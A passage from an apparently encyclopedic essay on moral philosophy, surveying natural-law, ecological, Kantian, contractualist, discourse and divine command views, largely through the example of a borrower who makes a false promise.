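She then compared the amoral person with a teenager who smokes and doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most people would say that the teenager has a reason to stop, whatever he feels now. If so, reasons do not depend on present desires, and it is hard to explain why a person's future health should give him a reason but other people's needs should not. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all reasons come from present desires. It is less effective against someone who thinks that they come from a person's own interests over a lifetime, because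 the smoker's future health is one of his own interests.

A more serious difficulty is where the standard comes from. People everywhere lie and cheat, and a biologist might well include this in an account of how human beings live. Scott Woodcock put this to Foot's followers as a dilemma. If natural norms are the only standard, the theory may approve of morally objectionable things. If it avoids that result, it must be relying on a standard that does not come from natural norms. Jessy Jordan accepts that Foot's standard goes beyond what is empirically typical of human beings, but denies that this is a fatal weakness.

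Jordan is probably right about what Foot meant, but the concession weakens her argument. Lott argues that fighting over females in the autumn is part of a good life for a bull elk, even though the injuries that often result are bad for it. Nobody would accept a similar argument for brawling among men, however typical it was. Anyone can watch hedgehogs to find out how they defend themselves, but a description of human life can support Foot's conclusions only if it already contains some view about which parts of that life are good.

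### The argument against contraception

The best-known modern verdict based on natural law is the Catholic Church's ban on contraception. Paul VI (1968) restated the ban in *Humanae Vitae*, a letter addressed to Catholics and "all men of good will". He argues that sexual intercourse in marriage has two meanings, because it unites husband and wife and makes them capable of creating new life. God has joined these meanings, in his view, and people may not separate them on their own initiative. He concludes that contraception is wrong because it separates them, even when a couple has good reasons for using it, since nobody may do evil to bring about good.

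Paul VI supports this with a comparison. Everyone can see that a husband who forces himself on his wife against her reasonable wishes is not performing an act of love. Paul VI thinks that people who accept this should also accept that a sexual act deprived of its power to transmit life goes against the nature of man and woman.

The ban does not cover everything that prevents conception. A couple may have intercourse when they know they are infertile, and a patient may have medical treatment that causes infertility as a side effect. For serious reasons, a couple may also space their children by having intercourse only on infertile days. Paul VI concedes that this couple wants to avoid a pregnancy just as much as a couple who use contraceptives. But he distinguishes them because the first couple uses a faculty as nature provides it, while the second obstructs its natural development.

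This argument is partly theological, since it refers to God's design and Paul VI claims authority for the Church to interpret the natural law. But he also thought his contemporaries could see that the teaching was in harmony with human reason, so it is fair to ask whether the argument persuades people who share his general approach.

Many of them were not persuaded. According to Catholic Treasury Network's *Of Human Life*, most members of the commission that studied the question for the Pope had recommended changing the teaching. One argument for change, which Paul VI himself mentions, is that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but each sexual act need not be. On this view, a couple who have brought up four children and now use contraceptives have fully respected the good of procreation. Paul VI replies that other, fertile acts cannot justify one that is intrinsically wrong.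 That is true, but the two sides disagree about whether a contraceptive act is intrinsically wrong. The American theologian Charles Curran, a leader of the Catholic dissent in 1968, objected that the Pope had confused the physical structure of an act with its moral character.

Even supporters of the ban disagree about the reasons for it. One traditional argument holds that people must never divert a bodily faculty from its natural purpose. Finnis calls this argument "ridiculous" in any form strong enough to yield the conclusions its defenders want. The argument would seem to condemn chewing sugar-free gum, which uses the mouth and stomach without providing nourishment.

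Finnis nevertheless accepts the ban on contraception. In 1988 he, Grisez, Boyle and William May argued that people who use contraception choose to prevent a possible new life from beginning, and so act against the basic good of life. They held that a couple who abstain on fertile days only refrain from an act that might have produced a child. This argument depends on the belief that preventing a life from beginning violates the good of life, rather than on the purposes of organs. A person could accept all seven of Finnis's goods and still doubt that belief, since a child who is never conceived loses nothing.

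### The Stoics

The ancient Stoics asked people to follow the natural world at large, which neither Finnis nor Foot does. Finnis thinks that the Stoics, unlike Aquinas, based their norms on judgements about nature.

Zeno of Citium, who founded Stoicism in Athens in about 300 BC, described the goal of life as living in agreement with nature. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics began their argument with animals, whose first impulse is to preserve themselves. Humans start the same way but later develop reason, and from then on living naturally means living rationally. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, added that each person's nature is part of the nature of the universe, which is rational throughout. For the Stoics, therefore, following human nature also meant living in harmony with the universe.

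Stoics look after their health, families and property because it is natural to prefer these things, but they do not treat them as what matters most. The later Stoic Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that he would choose what was naturally preferable as long as he did not know what was going to happen, but that if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. Chrysippus added that a foot would want to get muddy if it had a mind, presumably because it would know that it belonged to someone who had to walk through mud. A Stoic in the village by the marsh could drain it without feeling that he had done wrong, and would try to accept malaria if he still caught it.

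Stoics also recognized duties to other people, as fellow members of one rational community, but they disagreed about how much these duties required. Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, describes a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. If he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall. The Stoic Antipater held that he must tell them, because nature has made the common interest his own. Antipater's teacher, Diogenes of Babylon, thought that a seller must not deceive anyone but need not volunteer everything he knows. Both would have condemned the borrower's false promise. Their disagreement about the merchant suggests that "follow nature" leaves a lot for people to work out by other means.

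The Stoics had a strong reason to accept whatever nature brought, because they believed a perfectly rational providence had arranged it. Someone who doubts that nature has purposes lacks that reason, though the advice not to rage against what one cannot change is still good.

### Daoist non-forcing action

Daoism recommends a harmony that does not depend on a providential plan. Its two main early texts, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, date largely from the fourth and third centuries BC. Their ideal of *wu wei*, literally "non-action", is closer to acting without forcing things.

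The standard illustration, from the *Zhuangzi*, is a cook cutting up an ox for his lord. Ordinary cooks need a new knife every month because they hack, and good cooks need one every year because they cut. This cook has used the same knife for nineteen years because he guides it through the gaps between the joints. When he comes to a difficult place, he slows down and moves the blade very slightly.

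Another story in the *Zhuangzi* shows what goes wrong when people force things. The Marquis of Lu was so pleased with a rare seabird that he gave it wine, music and a feast of meat. The bird was terrified and died within three days. The Marquis meant well, but he had treated the bird as he would have liked to be treated. The *Daodejing* applies the same idea to politics. It advises rulers to govern a large state as one cooks a small fish, which falls apart if the cook keeps poking it. It also warns that more laws produce more thieves.

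A person who took this advice would study how something works before interfering with it, look for the smallest change that is enough, and give up ambitions that can succeed only by force. The advice is sensible, particularly for people with power over things they do not understand, but it is mostly about how to act and much less about what to aim at. A pickpocket, for example, can have the cook's light touch. A Daoist might answer that someone free of forced ambitions would not want to pick pockets. That may be true, but the answer depends on a view about which desires are natural.

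### Leopold's land ethic

Aldo Leopold (1887–1948), an American forester and expert on managing wildlife, drew his idea of natural order from ecology. In "The Land Ethic", an essay published in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he observes that every system of ethics so far has rested on the idea that individuals belong to a community whose members depend on one another. Ecologists have found that people also depend on soils, waters, plants and animals. He concludes that the moral community should include these too, and that human beings are ordinary members of it, not its conquerors.

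Leopold judges an act right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong when it tends to do the opposite. The biotic community is the living things in a place and the soil and water that support them.

He had learned the importance of stability from his own mistake. As a young man he shot wolves because he thought fewer wolves would mean more deer and better hunting. He later saw mountains where people had killed all the wolves. The deer had multiplied, eaten every bush and seedling within reach, and then starved.

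By this test, landowners should consider more than profit. Leopold estimated that no more than 5% of Wisconsin's 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals had any economic use, although the useful ones probably depended on many of the others. A farmer who follows the land ethic will therefore keep some woodland that earns nothing and put up with some predators. He may still farm and hunt, as Leopold did. Draining the marsh would be wrong by this test, unless the villagers' health can be considered on other grounds.

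Ecologists have since become more doubtful that natural communities are stable, because fires, storms and new species constantly change them even where there are no people. J. Baird Callicott, the philosopher who has done most to defend Leopold, responded by revising the test to permit disturbances of roughly the scale and speed that occur in nature. This would allow a farmer to clear a field but not a company to clear a whole forest in a decade.

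### Regan's objection and Callicott's reply

Tom Regan, an American philosopher, made the most famous objection to the land ethic in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that if what is right depends on the good of the community, individuals matter only for what they contribute to it. Regan imagined a choice between killing a human being and destroying a rare wildflower. There are plenty of human beings, and the flower might well contribute more to the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole, so Leopold's test would seem to favour killing the human. Regan called this "environmental fascism". He held that every creature with a life that can go well or badly for it, including any normal adult mammal, has a right not to be treated as a mere means to the good of others.

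Callicott had held the position that Regan attacked. In a 1980 article, he wrote that an individual deer is less precious the more deer there are, and that environmentalists apply the same reasoning to people.

Callicott later withdrew from this position and argued that Leopold had meant the land ethic to add to older duties, not replace them. People belong to several communities at once, including families, nations, humanity and the biotic community, and each gives them duties. To settle conflicts, Callicott proposed two principles in 1999. Duties from closer and older communities take priority over those from more distant and recent ones. But duties that protect stronger interests take priority over those that protect weaker ones. Parents should feed their own children before other people's, for instance, but should not buy them luxuries while a neighbour's child starves.

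Callicott applied the principles to the dispute over logging in the ancient forests of the American Northwest, home of the threatened spotted owl. The loggers belong to the human community, so their claims come first. But he concluded that the forests should be preserved, because logging threatened the existence of the forests and their species, while the loggers could replace the jobs they stood to lose.

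This reply saves the human being in Regan's example, who belongs to the closer community and has a very strong interest in staying alive. It would also let the villagers drain their marsh if there were no other way to stop the malaria. Leopold's test alone would not have given either result, so the view now depends heavily on the priority principles. It also protects people far more than animals. Callicott's land manager may still shoot healthy deer to protect a hillside, which Regan also objected to.

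### Naess and deep ecology

Arne Naess (1912–2009), a Norwegian philosopher and mountaineer, introduced the term "deep ecology" in a 1973 article. He contrasted it with a "shallow" movement that fights pollution and resource depletion to protect the health and prosperity of people in rich countries. Deep ecologists believe that other forms of life have, in principle, the same right as humans to live and flourish. Naess included "in principle" because he accepted that people cannot live without some killing and exploitation.

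In 1984 Arne Naess and the American philosopher George Sessions drew up an eight-point platform. They held that human and non-human life both have value in themselves, and that people have no right to reduce the richness and diversity of life except to satisfy vital needs. They also called for a much smaller human population and for attention to the quality of life instead of a rising standard of living. Anyone who agreed, they wrote, was obliged to help bring about these changes. Naess had already taken action in 1970, when he joined protesters who chained themselves to rocks to stop a dam at the Mardøla waterfall in Norway.

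Naess thought people could support the platform for different reasons, and expected Christians, Buddhists and others to reach it from their own beliefs. His own reason was his belief that as people mature, they identify with more and more of the living world, until protecting it feels like protecting themselves and no longer requires a sense of duty. He once watched through a microscope as a flea died in a drop of acid, and felt a painful compassion because he saw himself in it.

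This is an attractive account of why some people care about nature, but it gives no reason to care to those who feel nothing for the flea. It also offers no way to decide what to do when the living things one identifies with have conflicting needs, as the villagers and the life of the marsh do. The answer depends on what counts as a vital need. Protection from malaria surely counts and a golf course does not, but Naess and Sessions deliberately left the term vague to allow for different judgments in different circumstances.

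The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha argued in 1989 that this kind of vagueness can hurt the poor. He pointed to tiger reserves in India, where the authorities had moved villagers off the land with the encouragement of conservationists, many of them foreign. The villagers' need for grazing and firewood seems vital in Naess's sense, but officials, not the villagers, had decided what the land was for.

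## Human reasoning: the case for working ethics out ourselves

Guha objected to the Indian tiger reserves partly because villagers had to live with a rule that other people had worked out for them. Many philosophers who look to human reasoning for ethics take such complaints seriously. They hold that a rule binds people only if those people could accept it after thinking it through.

The four best-known methods come from Kant, T. M. Scanlon, Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls. Each is a procedure that people can apply to Kant's example of a borrower who is thinking of promising to repay a loan although he knows he can't.

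### Kant's tests

Kant's procedure starts from a person's maxim, the principle he is acting on. In one of Kant's examples, a man's maxim is that whenever he thinks he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to pay it back, knowing that he never will. He then has to imagine that everyone acts on this maxim, as if by a law of nature, and ask whether he could will such a world while still acting on the maxim himself.

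Kant thinks a borrower could not will that everyone in need get loans by falsely promising to repay them. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, but the borrower's plan works only if the lender believes him. He would have to will both that false promises get people loans and that they don't, which is a contradiction. Kant objects that the borrower needs other people to keep a rule from which he exempts himself. This objection doesn't depend on his lie destroying trust, which one lie almost certainly won't do.

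Some maxims pass this test but fail a second one. In Kant's example, a prosperous man decides never to cheat or help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everybody lived like this. But he thinks the man can't will that everybody do so, because the man will sometimes need help and would have no hope of getting it.

A common objection is that the result of Kant's test depends on how people describe what they are doing. Suppose the borrower's maxim is to make false promises only on his fortieth birthday, to lenders with red beards. Everyone could act on that without much harm to trust. Defenders of Kant reply that a maxim has to include the person's real reason, and the borrower's reason is that he needs money. This reply rules out contrived maxims, but it also means that applying the test properly requires knowing one's own motives, and Kant himself thought nobody could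 be certain of those.

Kant's formula of humanity is easier to apply. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A dishonest borrower treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender doesn't know the purpose of the transaction and so can't share it or choose to refuse. An honest borrower also uses the lender to get money, but the lender knows the terms and can turn him down.

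Kant regarded the two formulas as versions of one law, but he came to rely mostly on the formula of humanity. Allen Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, counts sixteen ethical duties in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* and finds that Kant derives fifteen of them from the formula of humanity and only one, the duty to help others, from the formula of universal law.

Neither formula makes an exception for a desperate borrower. His need is already part of the maxim that fails the first test, and the lender doesn't know what he is agreeing to, however great that need is.

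### Scanlon: principles nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon, an American philosopher, starts from the idea that people should be able to justify their actions to each other. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. His view is known as contractualism, though it doesn't depend on any actual agreement. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* gives two reasons for this. People disagree too much to settle on principles, and some self-sacrificing people would agree to principles that are very bad for them, which wouldn't make it right to treat them badly.

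To test a principle, one imagines how people's lives would go if everyone adopted it, and looks for the person with the strongest complaint. That person can reasonably reject the principle if some alternative would give nobody an equally strong complaint. Complaints must rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anyone in the same position would have, such as injury, poverty or being unable to trust other people, rather than on personal ones such as an unusual love of money.

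A principle might let people who are short of money get loans by making false promises. Lenders can complain that they lose their money, and that they can't protect themselves because they can't tell whom to believe. Under a principle that forbids such promises, the borrower can complain that he may have to go without the loan, which could be a serious burden. But the permissive principle would do little to relieve that burden, since lenders who knew that people lived by it would stop lending on trust. Honest people in need would then lose their loans too. The lender therefore seems to have the stronger complaint, which makes the false promise wrong.

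In *Scanlon's Principle M*, Lee quotes Scanlon's rule for cases of this kind. Without special justification, a person may not get someone to act by leading them to expect something in return that he doesn't intend to give, if he can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss. The qualifications matter if, for example, the borrower's child will die without medicine and the lender is so rich that he would hardly miss the money. The lender's complaint is then much weaker than the child's, so Scanlon's method can allow an exception that Kant's tests do not.

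The rule also doesn't mention promises. David Hume argued that promises bind people only because of a social convention. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that Scanlon disagrees because he thinks it is wrong to mislead people about what you will do, even where no such convention exists. In one of his examples, a man gets a stranger to return the man's spear by leading the stranger to expect his own boomerang back, then walks off without returning it. The two have no shared practice of promising, but the stranger still has a good complaint.

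Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, which separates him from utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. In his best-known example, equipment in a television transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones during the World Cup final and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. A utilitarian has to add up the disappointment of millions of viewers, which may come to more than Jones's pain. For Scanlon, no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, so the broadcast must stop.

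This seems right, but the same restriction is harder to defend when the harms are closer in severity. If rescuers can save either one person from death or a million people from blindness, comparing complaints one by one favours the single person. Scanlon replied that death and blindness belong to the same broad category of seriousness, and that within a category, the number of people affected can break the tie. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works.

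They also disagree about whether complaints should depend on how things turn out or on the risks people faced beforehand. Suikkanen describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Most people would choose the second vaccine for their own child. But about a thousand children would then die, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

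Judging by risks gives the better answer here, but it might also allow doctors to pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments, if everyone's chance of being picked was small enough and the benefits were large enough.

The borrower might accept that the lender could reject his principle and still ask why he should care. Scanlon answers that people have good reason to want a relationship of "mutual recognition" with others, in which each can defend their conduct to the rest. A borrower who lies to the lender gives up that relationship. This answer is more attractive than an appeal to fear of getting caught, but it depends on the borrower being able to see the relationship's value.

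Another objection is that the test is redundant. If the lie is wrong because it costs the lender his money, it seems unnecessary to add that he could reject a principle permitting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that Scanlon distinguishes wrongness from the features that make an act unjustifiable. On his view, the loss helps to make the lie unjustifiable, and the lie's wrongness consists in its being unjustifiable. Adams makes the same kind of claim when he says that wrongness is being contrary to a loving God's commands.

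### Habermas: putting the question to everyone affected

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, thought it was a mistake to have people do this reasoning alone, as Kant's borrower and Scanlon's both can. Habermas (1998) objects that Kant assumed each person could imagine being in everyone else's situation. That might be possible among people who live in similar ways and want similar things. Where they don't, each person has to test a proposed rule from their own point of view, and they have to talk to each other.

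Habermas therefore replaces Kant's test with the discourse principle. As *Habermas' Theory of Discourse Ethics* words it, a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone affected approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a discussion. In that discussion, everyone who can contribute may take part, question any claim and express their own needs, and nobody may use threats or pressure. For a moral norm, the participants must also be able to accept the foreseeable effects of everyone following it.

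The borrower would have to propose openly that people in need may promise repayment without meaning it. Lenders would object, and so would honest borrowers who need lenders to trust them. He could hardly answer them, since his plan depends on the lender not knowing about it. The discussion might still help him, because a lender who heard how desperate he was might offer him more time, and the participants might agree on a rule for relieving debtors who cannot pay. People who reason alone can easily miss such solutions because they don't know what others would accept.

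Habermas also argues for the rules of discussion themselves. Anyone who seriously tries to convince others already assumes that reasons should decide the matter, and so contradicts himself if he silences people who might have good reasons. This works well against someone who joins an argument and then cheats. But it doesn't show that people must settle conflicts by argument, so it fails against the borrower if he prefers to take the money without discussing it.

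The words "or could meet" also matter, because no real discussion includes everyone affected. Some people are absent or not yet born, and animals can't take part. Somebody has to imagine what those people would say, and Habermas had criticised Kant for relying on that.

### Rawls: adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) described a method that starts with moral judgements about particular cases rather than with a single test. A person sets aside any judgements that they made while upset or frightened, or that they stand to gain from, and looks for principles that would explain the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever seems less credible. They continue until their principles and judgements fit together, a state Rawls called "reflective equilibrium".

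The borrower has to set aside his feeling that this lie would be all right, since he stands to gain from it, but he can still consult his judgements about other people's lies. Perhaps he is sure that a swindler who cheats a widow out of her savings does wrong, and tries the principle that nobody may deceive anyone. He is equally sure that a person hiding a refugee may lie to the men hunting for her, so he revises the principle, perhaps to say that nobody may use deceit to take what belongs to someone else. The new principle fits both judgements and rules out his own false promise. He may have to revise it again if he thinks of a starving man who tricks a rich one out of a loaf of bread.

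Any judgement or principle can be revised. People have given up moral beliefs that once seemed obvious because they could not reconcile them with beliefs they held more firmly. Rawls later stressed that people should also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them, not only make their existing views consistent.

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, objected that making beliefs consistent does not make them credible if they were not credible to begin with. A set of prejudices can be consistent. Considering rival theories reduces this danger, but two careful people who start with very different judgements may still reach different conclusions. Defenders usually reply that there is nowhere else to start, because anyone who rejects a moral belief has to rely on another belief that seems more certain. Divine command and natural law theorists probably have to do this too.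 Adams relied partly on his own sense of which acts are wrong, and Finnis asked his readers whether knowledge seemed good to them.

### Discovering moral truths or making them

People who use any of these methods can still disagree about whether they are discovering moral truths. Moral realists in the strict sense think good reasoning leads people to truths that already existed, much as a proof leads a mathematician to a fact about numbers, while constructivists think there were no moral truths before the reasoning.

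Realists think moral reasoning is like cutting a cake, and constructivists think it is more like a series of fair bets. Both examples come from Rawls. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last slice, everyone will probably get an equal share. This procedure is good only because an equal division is fair regardless of how it is reached. With fair bets, nobody can say in advance how much money each person ought to end up with. If no one cheats, any result is fair because of how it came about.

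Rawls used the second model for justice. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it, and held that those principles would be just because people had chosen them under fair conditions. Reflective equilibrium, by contrast, suits either side. A realist can use it to find out what is true, as a scientist adjusts theories and observations to fit each other.

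Scanlon's position is mixed. He thinks an act's wrongness depends on what people could reasonably reject, but that facts about what people have reason to do, such as Jones's reason to object to electric shocks, do not depend on any procedure. Kant's position is harder to classify. He writes that the will can consider itself the author of the moral law, which sounds like constructivism. But Kain (2011), in *Interpreting Kant's Theory of Divine Commands*, reports that Kant denied that anyone, even God, could be its author, because the law is necessary and nobody enacted it.

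Realists have to explain what moral facts are and how people know them. Constructivists avoid some of that difficulty, but they have to explain what makes their procedure for reaching moral conclusions the right one. If the answer is that it treats people fairly, then at least one moral truth seems to come before the procedure. To avoid this, some constructivists try to start from something with no moral content, such as what acting or valuing things involves.

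### Korsgaard and Street on what agents must value

Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. They find these in their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a teacher. A teacher who values being one has a reason to mark essays fairly. She might stop caring about teaching, but if she gave up every such identity, she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that people who act for any reason must value their own humanity, because their need for reasons comes from being human.

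She then argues that people must value humanity in others too, because reasons are by nature shareable. If the borrower's humanity gives his own needs a claim on him, the lender's humanity gives the lender's needs a claim on the borrower as well. A false promise therefore conflicts with a value that the borrower relies on whenever he acts.

Jeffrey and Maglio (2025), in *A Kantian Approach to Objective Morality and God's Existence*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of the idea that agents are subject to such standards because they are agents. In the strong version, which they attribute to Korsgaard, someone who fails to meet the standard does not count as acting. In the weak version, people are subject to the standard because they can reflect on reasons, whether or not they do. The weak version fits the borrower better, because he is acting when he lies and the lender can blame him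 for it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His practical identity seems to give him reasons to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that he has obligations of a sort, but said that further reflection would show him he had to give up the role. Her answer depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing other people's, which is the hardest to accept. A chess player understands that her opponent has a reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help him. The borrower could think of the lender's reasons in the same way. David Enoch has raised a different objection, that someone could ask why they should care about being an agent at all.

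Sharon Street, another American philosopher, agrees with Korsgaard that nothing is valuable independently of creatures who value things. But she denies that valuing something commits a person to morality. In her view, people's reasons follow from their own values together with the facts, so people can be mistaken about what they have reason to do. If the borrower cares about his friendship with the lender, he has a reason not to lie, even if he hasn't noticed that the lie would ruin the friendship.

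Some requirements apply to everyone who values anything. If a man says he wants above all to save his shop, and knows that only a loan will save it, he must see some reason to look for a loan, or he does not really have that aim. But Street thinks these requirements have no particular moral content. She imagines a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer, and who has thought everything through consistently. She accepts that he has no reason to stop. Other people still have excellent reasons to stop him. She also doubts that anyone quite like him has ever existed, because human beings share so much of their nature and history.

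If Korsgaard's argument worked, morality would have authority over everyone. Street's theory is easier to believe, since few people doubt that their values give them reasons. But on her theory, whether the borrower has a reason to be honest depends on what he cares about. Street could call a Nazi mistaken, as Foot wanted to, if his cruelty conflicted with his deeper values, but not if he was perfectly consistent.

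### The advantages of reasoning

Supporters of human reasoning point out that it requires no revelation. A borrower who has never heard of the Bible or the Quran can still ask whether he could will his maxim as a law or defend it to the lender. This is useful in a society with many religions and nonbelievers, because people can use the same method without first agreeing about God. In Sterba's collection of papers on ethics without God, Yuanxin Liu argues that consensus is a better guarantee for ethics than gods are. Liu's example is Confucian ethics, which began with duties to blood relations and later produced a version of the golden rule.

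Anyone can also criticise the conclusions people reach by reasoning, and the critic's rank or religion makes no difference to whether the criticism is sound. In 1797 Kant wrote that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Many of his admirers find this appalling, and they can say so without appealing to a higher authority. Korsgaard has argued that Kant's own test of universal law permits the lie, because the murderer assumes that nobody knows his plan and so would believe the lie even if everyone told it. Readers have also used Kant's principles to condemn what he wrote about race.

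Human reasoning's most important advantage as a source of authority is that the people who have to follow a rule can see the reason for it. A believer may know that God forbids something without knowing why, but a borrower who works out that the lender could not agree to a false promise of repayment also learns why making one is wrong. He needs no philosophy for this, and Kant thought that philosophers were more likely than ordinary people to confuse themselves with irrelevant considerations.

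These are good reasons to use human reasoning as a source of moral knowledge, though bias and disagreement often spoil the results. These reasons don't prove that reasoning makes moral claims true. Adams could accept all of them and add that God gave people the ability to reason so they could discover his commands.

### Kant on God and morality

Kant denied that morality could come from God's commands, but he thought that moral people still needed God in some way. Jeffrey and Maglio explain how he held both views. He believed that human knowledge requires both concepts and sense experience. Since nobody can experience God through the senses, he concluded that nobody can know that God exists and that the traditional proofs all fail. A morality that rested on God would therefore rest on something nobody could be sure of.

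Kant also thought that a law imposed from outside could not bind people unconditionally, because they would need some further interest, such as fear of punishment, to obey it. A borrower who is honest only because he fears hell does the right thing for the wrong reason. In the *Groundwork*, Kant adds that people cannot perceive God's perfection directly and have to form an idea of it from their own concepts, above all their moral ones, so basing morality on that idea would be circular. Without the moral concepts, they would be left with the idea of a powerful and vengeful being who desires glory, which is no foundation for morality.

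A divine command theorist can answer some of this. Adams's theory describes a loving God and does not require anyone to act from fear. But Adams relies on moral ideas to say what "loving" means, so he still faces the charge of circularity.

Kant brought God back in by asking what a good person can hope for. Morality demands virtue and people naturally want happiness, but in this world the virtuous are often unhappy. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argued that people have a duty to promote the "highest good", in which the virtuous are also happy. A duty has to be possible to fulfil, and only God could make this one possible, so people who accept the duty must assume that God exists. Jeffrey and Maglio find it unclear why there should be such a duty. They prefer the version of the argument in his other *Critiques*, which relies on hope. Someone who sees honest people suffer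 year after year may lose heart and give up, and belief in God protects them from that.

They also defend a less familiar argument from the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which begins with living things. Nobody can understand what a heart is, or why it matters that a bird's bones are hollow but not that they are white, without knowing what these parts do for the whole animal. Kant thought people therefore have to think of organisms as if they had purposes, and that their reason then leads them to look for a purpose in nature as a whole. Only a being whose worth needs no further explanation could be that purpose, and human beings qualify because they are capable of morality. People should therefore think of nature as the work of a moral author.

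Kant did not regard any of this as proof. He called it *Glaube*, "belief", meaning something people are justified in assuming when they act, even though they can't know it to be true. Even so, the argument from living things is much weaker now, because Darwin showed how hollow bones could develop without anybody intending them. The argument from hope does not depend on biology, but needing a belief in order to keep going is not evidence that the belief is true, and many people keep going without believing in God.

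Jeffrey and Maglio conclude that an objective ethics is possible without God, but that belief in God strengthens it. On this view, the borrower has a sufficient reason not to make the false promise, whatever he believes about God. If he remains poor, belief may help him stay honest.

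## The Euthyphro dilemma: does God's command need a prior standard?

Plato's *Euthyphro*, written in the fourth century BC, is a conversation between Socrates and Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his father over the death of one of the family's labourers. The labourer had killed a slave, and the father tied him up and left him in a ditch, where he died. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious to prosecute one's father. Euthyphro is certain that it is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is.

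After some failed attempts at a definition, Euthyphro answers that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them (10a). Euthyphro says that the gods love them because they are pious. Socrates points out that the definition then fails, because if an act's piety explains why the gods love it, their love can't also be what makes it pious.

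Plato was writing about piety and gods who love things, not about duty and a God who gives commands. In *The Euthyphro Problem Revisited*, Vogt argues that the dialogue is neither about divine command theory nor a defence of moral realism in today's sense. But philosophers can ask much the same question about a single God, which gives us the Euthyphro dilemma: does God command acts because they are right, or are they right because God commands them?

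Suppose God forbids Kant's borrower to make a false promise because the promise is wrong. God then has a good reason for the prohibition, and people can admire him for it. But the promise would be wrong even if God had never forbidden it, so divine command theory would be false. Some theists also raise a less serious objection, that a standard God did not create would limit his freedom. As *God and morality* describes the worry, people can depart from the moral order and God cannot, so he seems more restricted than they are. This is not very troubling, since someone who could never bring herself to torture a child lacks no freedom worth having.

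The British philosopher Richard Swinburne seeks a middle way, in which some moral truths hold necessarily, whatever God wills, and others depend on God's will. This is a reasonable position, but it means accepting that some of morality comes before any command.

If the promise is wrong because God forbids it, then God has full control over what people must do. Critics reply that his goodness would then be empty, that his commands would be arbitrary and that cruelty would be a duty if he commanded it. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

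### Goodness, arbitrariness and terrible commands

If being good means obeying God's rules, God is good only in that he obeys rules he made himself. That may show determination, but it is hardly what believers praise him for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the force of this objection depends on how much of ethics a theorist derives from God's will. Someone who derives only obligation from it can say that God is good because he is loving, faithful and just, since these are virtues and not duties. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that justice already consists of requirements, so God could not be just before he had required anything. A defender can answer that a person may see that justice, like temperance, is admirable and still wonder whether she is obliged to practise it.

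Someone who derives all of morality from God's will can't explain God's goodness by a prior moral standard. They might say instead that God is good *to us*, because he wants each creature to do well and has no favourites. But that answer is unavailable if every reason, moral or not, comes from God's will, because what is good for someone already gives a reason to act.

The charge of arbitrariness has a similar answer. If God's commands created all reasons, he could have had no reason to give one command rather than another. If they create only duties, he can have reasons of kindness or justice for giving them. Banning false promises, for instance, is kinder to lenders and honest borrowers than permitting them. God's reasons may not settle every detail, but people are used to duties that depend partly on chance. A woman may have duties to an elderly neighbour only because she happened to rent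 the flat next door.

A subtler version of the charge is about the structure of morality. Murder, for example, is wrong because it harms someone intentionally and intentional harm is wrong. Such explanations must end somewhere, and one might expect them to end in truths that could not have been otherwise, such as that unrelieved suffering is bad. But if God could just as well not have given some command, the duty it creates is neither necessary nor justified by a deeper moral truth. The encyclopedia's reply is that a basic moral fact might be contingent and still have a non-moral explanation, such as a command, and that calling a fact necessary does not explain it either. This seems fair for a duty to rest on a particular day, but it is much harder to accept for the wrongness of cruelty.

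In *What if God commanded something terrible?*, Morriston (2009) supposes that God commands people to choose some ten-year-olds at random every year and sacrifice them in a ritual that causes long and extreme pain. On the simplest version of divine command theory, whatever God commands is obligatory, so if God could command the sacrifices, they could be obligatory. But they could not be, so the theory is false. The argument is about what God could command, so replying that he has never commanded any such thing does not answer it. A defender has to deny that God could command the sacrifices, accept that they might be a duty, or change the theory.

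### The Mu'tazilites against the Ash'arites

Some Muslim theologians accepted that God's command could make seemingly wrong acts good. Al-Ash'ari said lying would be good if God declared it good, and *Al-Ghazālī's Divine Command Theory* (2021) describes al-Ghazali's response to the objections about arbitrariness and goodness as "biting the bullet". Al-Ghazali could accept this more comfortably than most people because he thought God has no duties.

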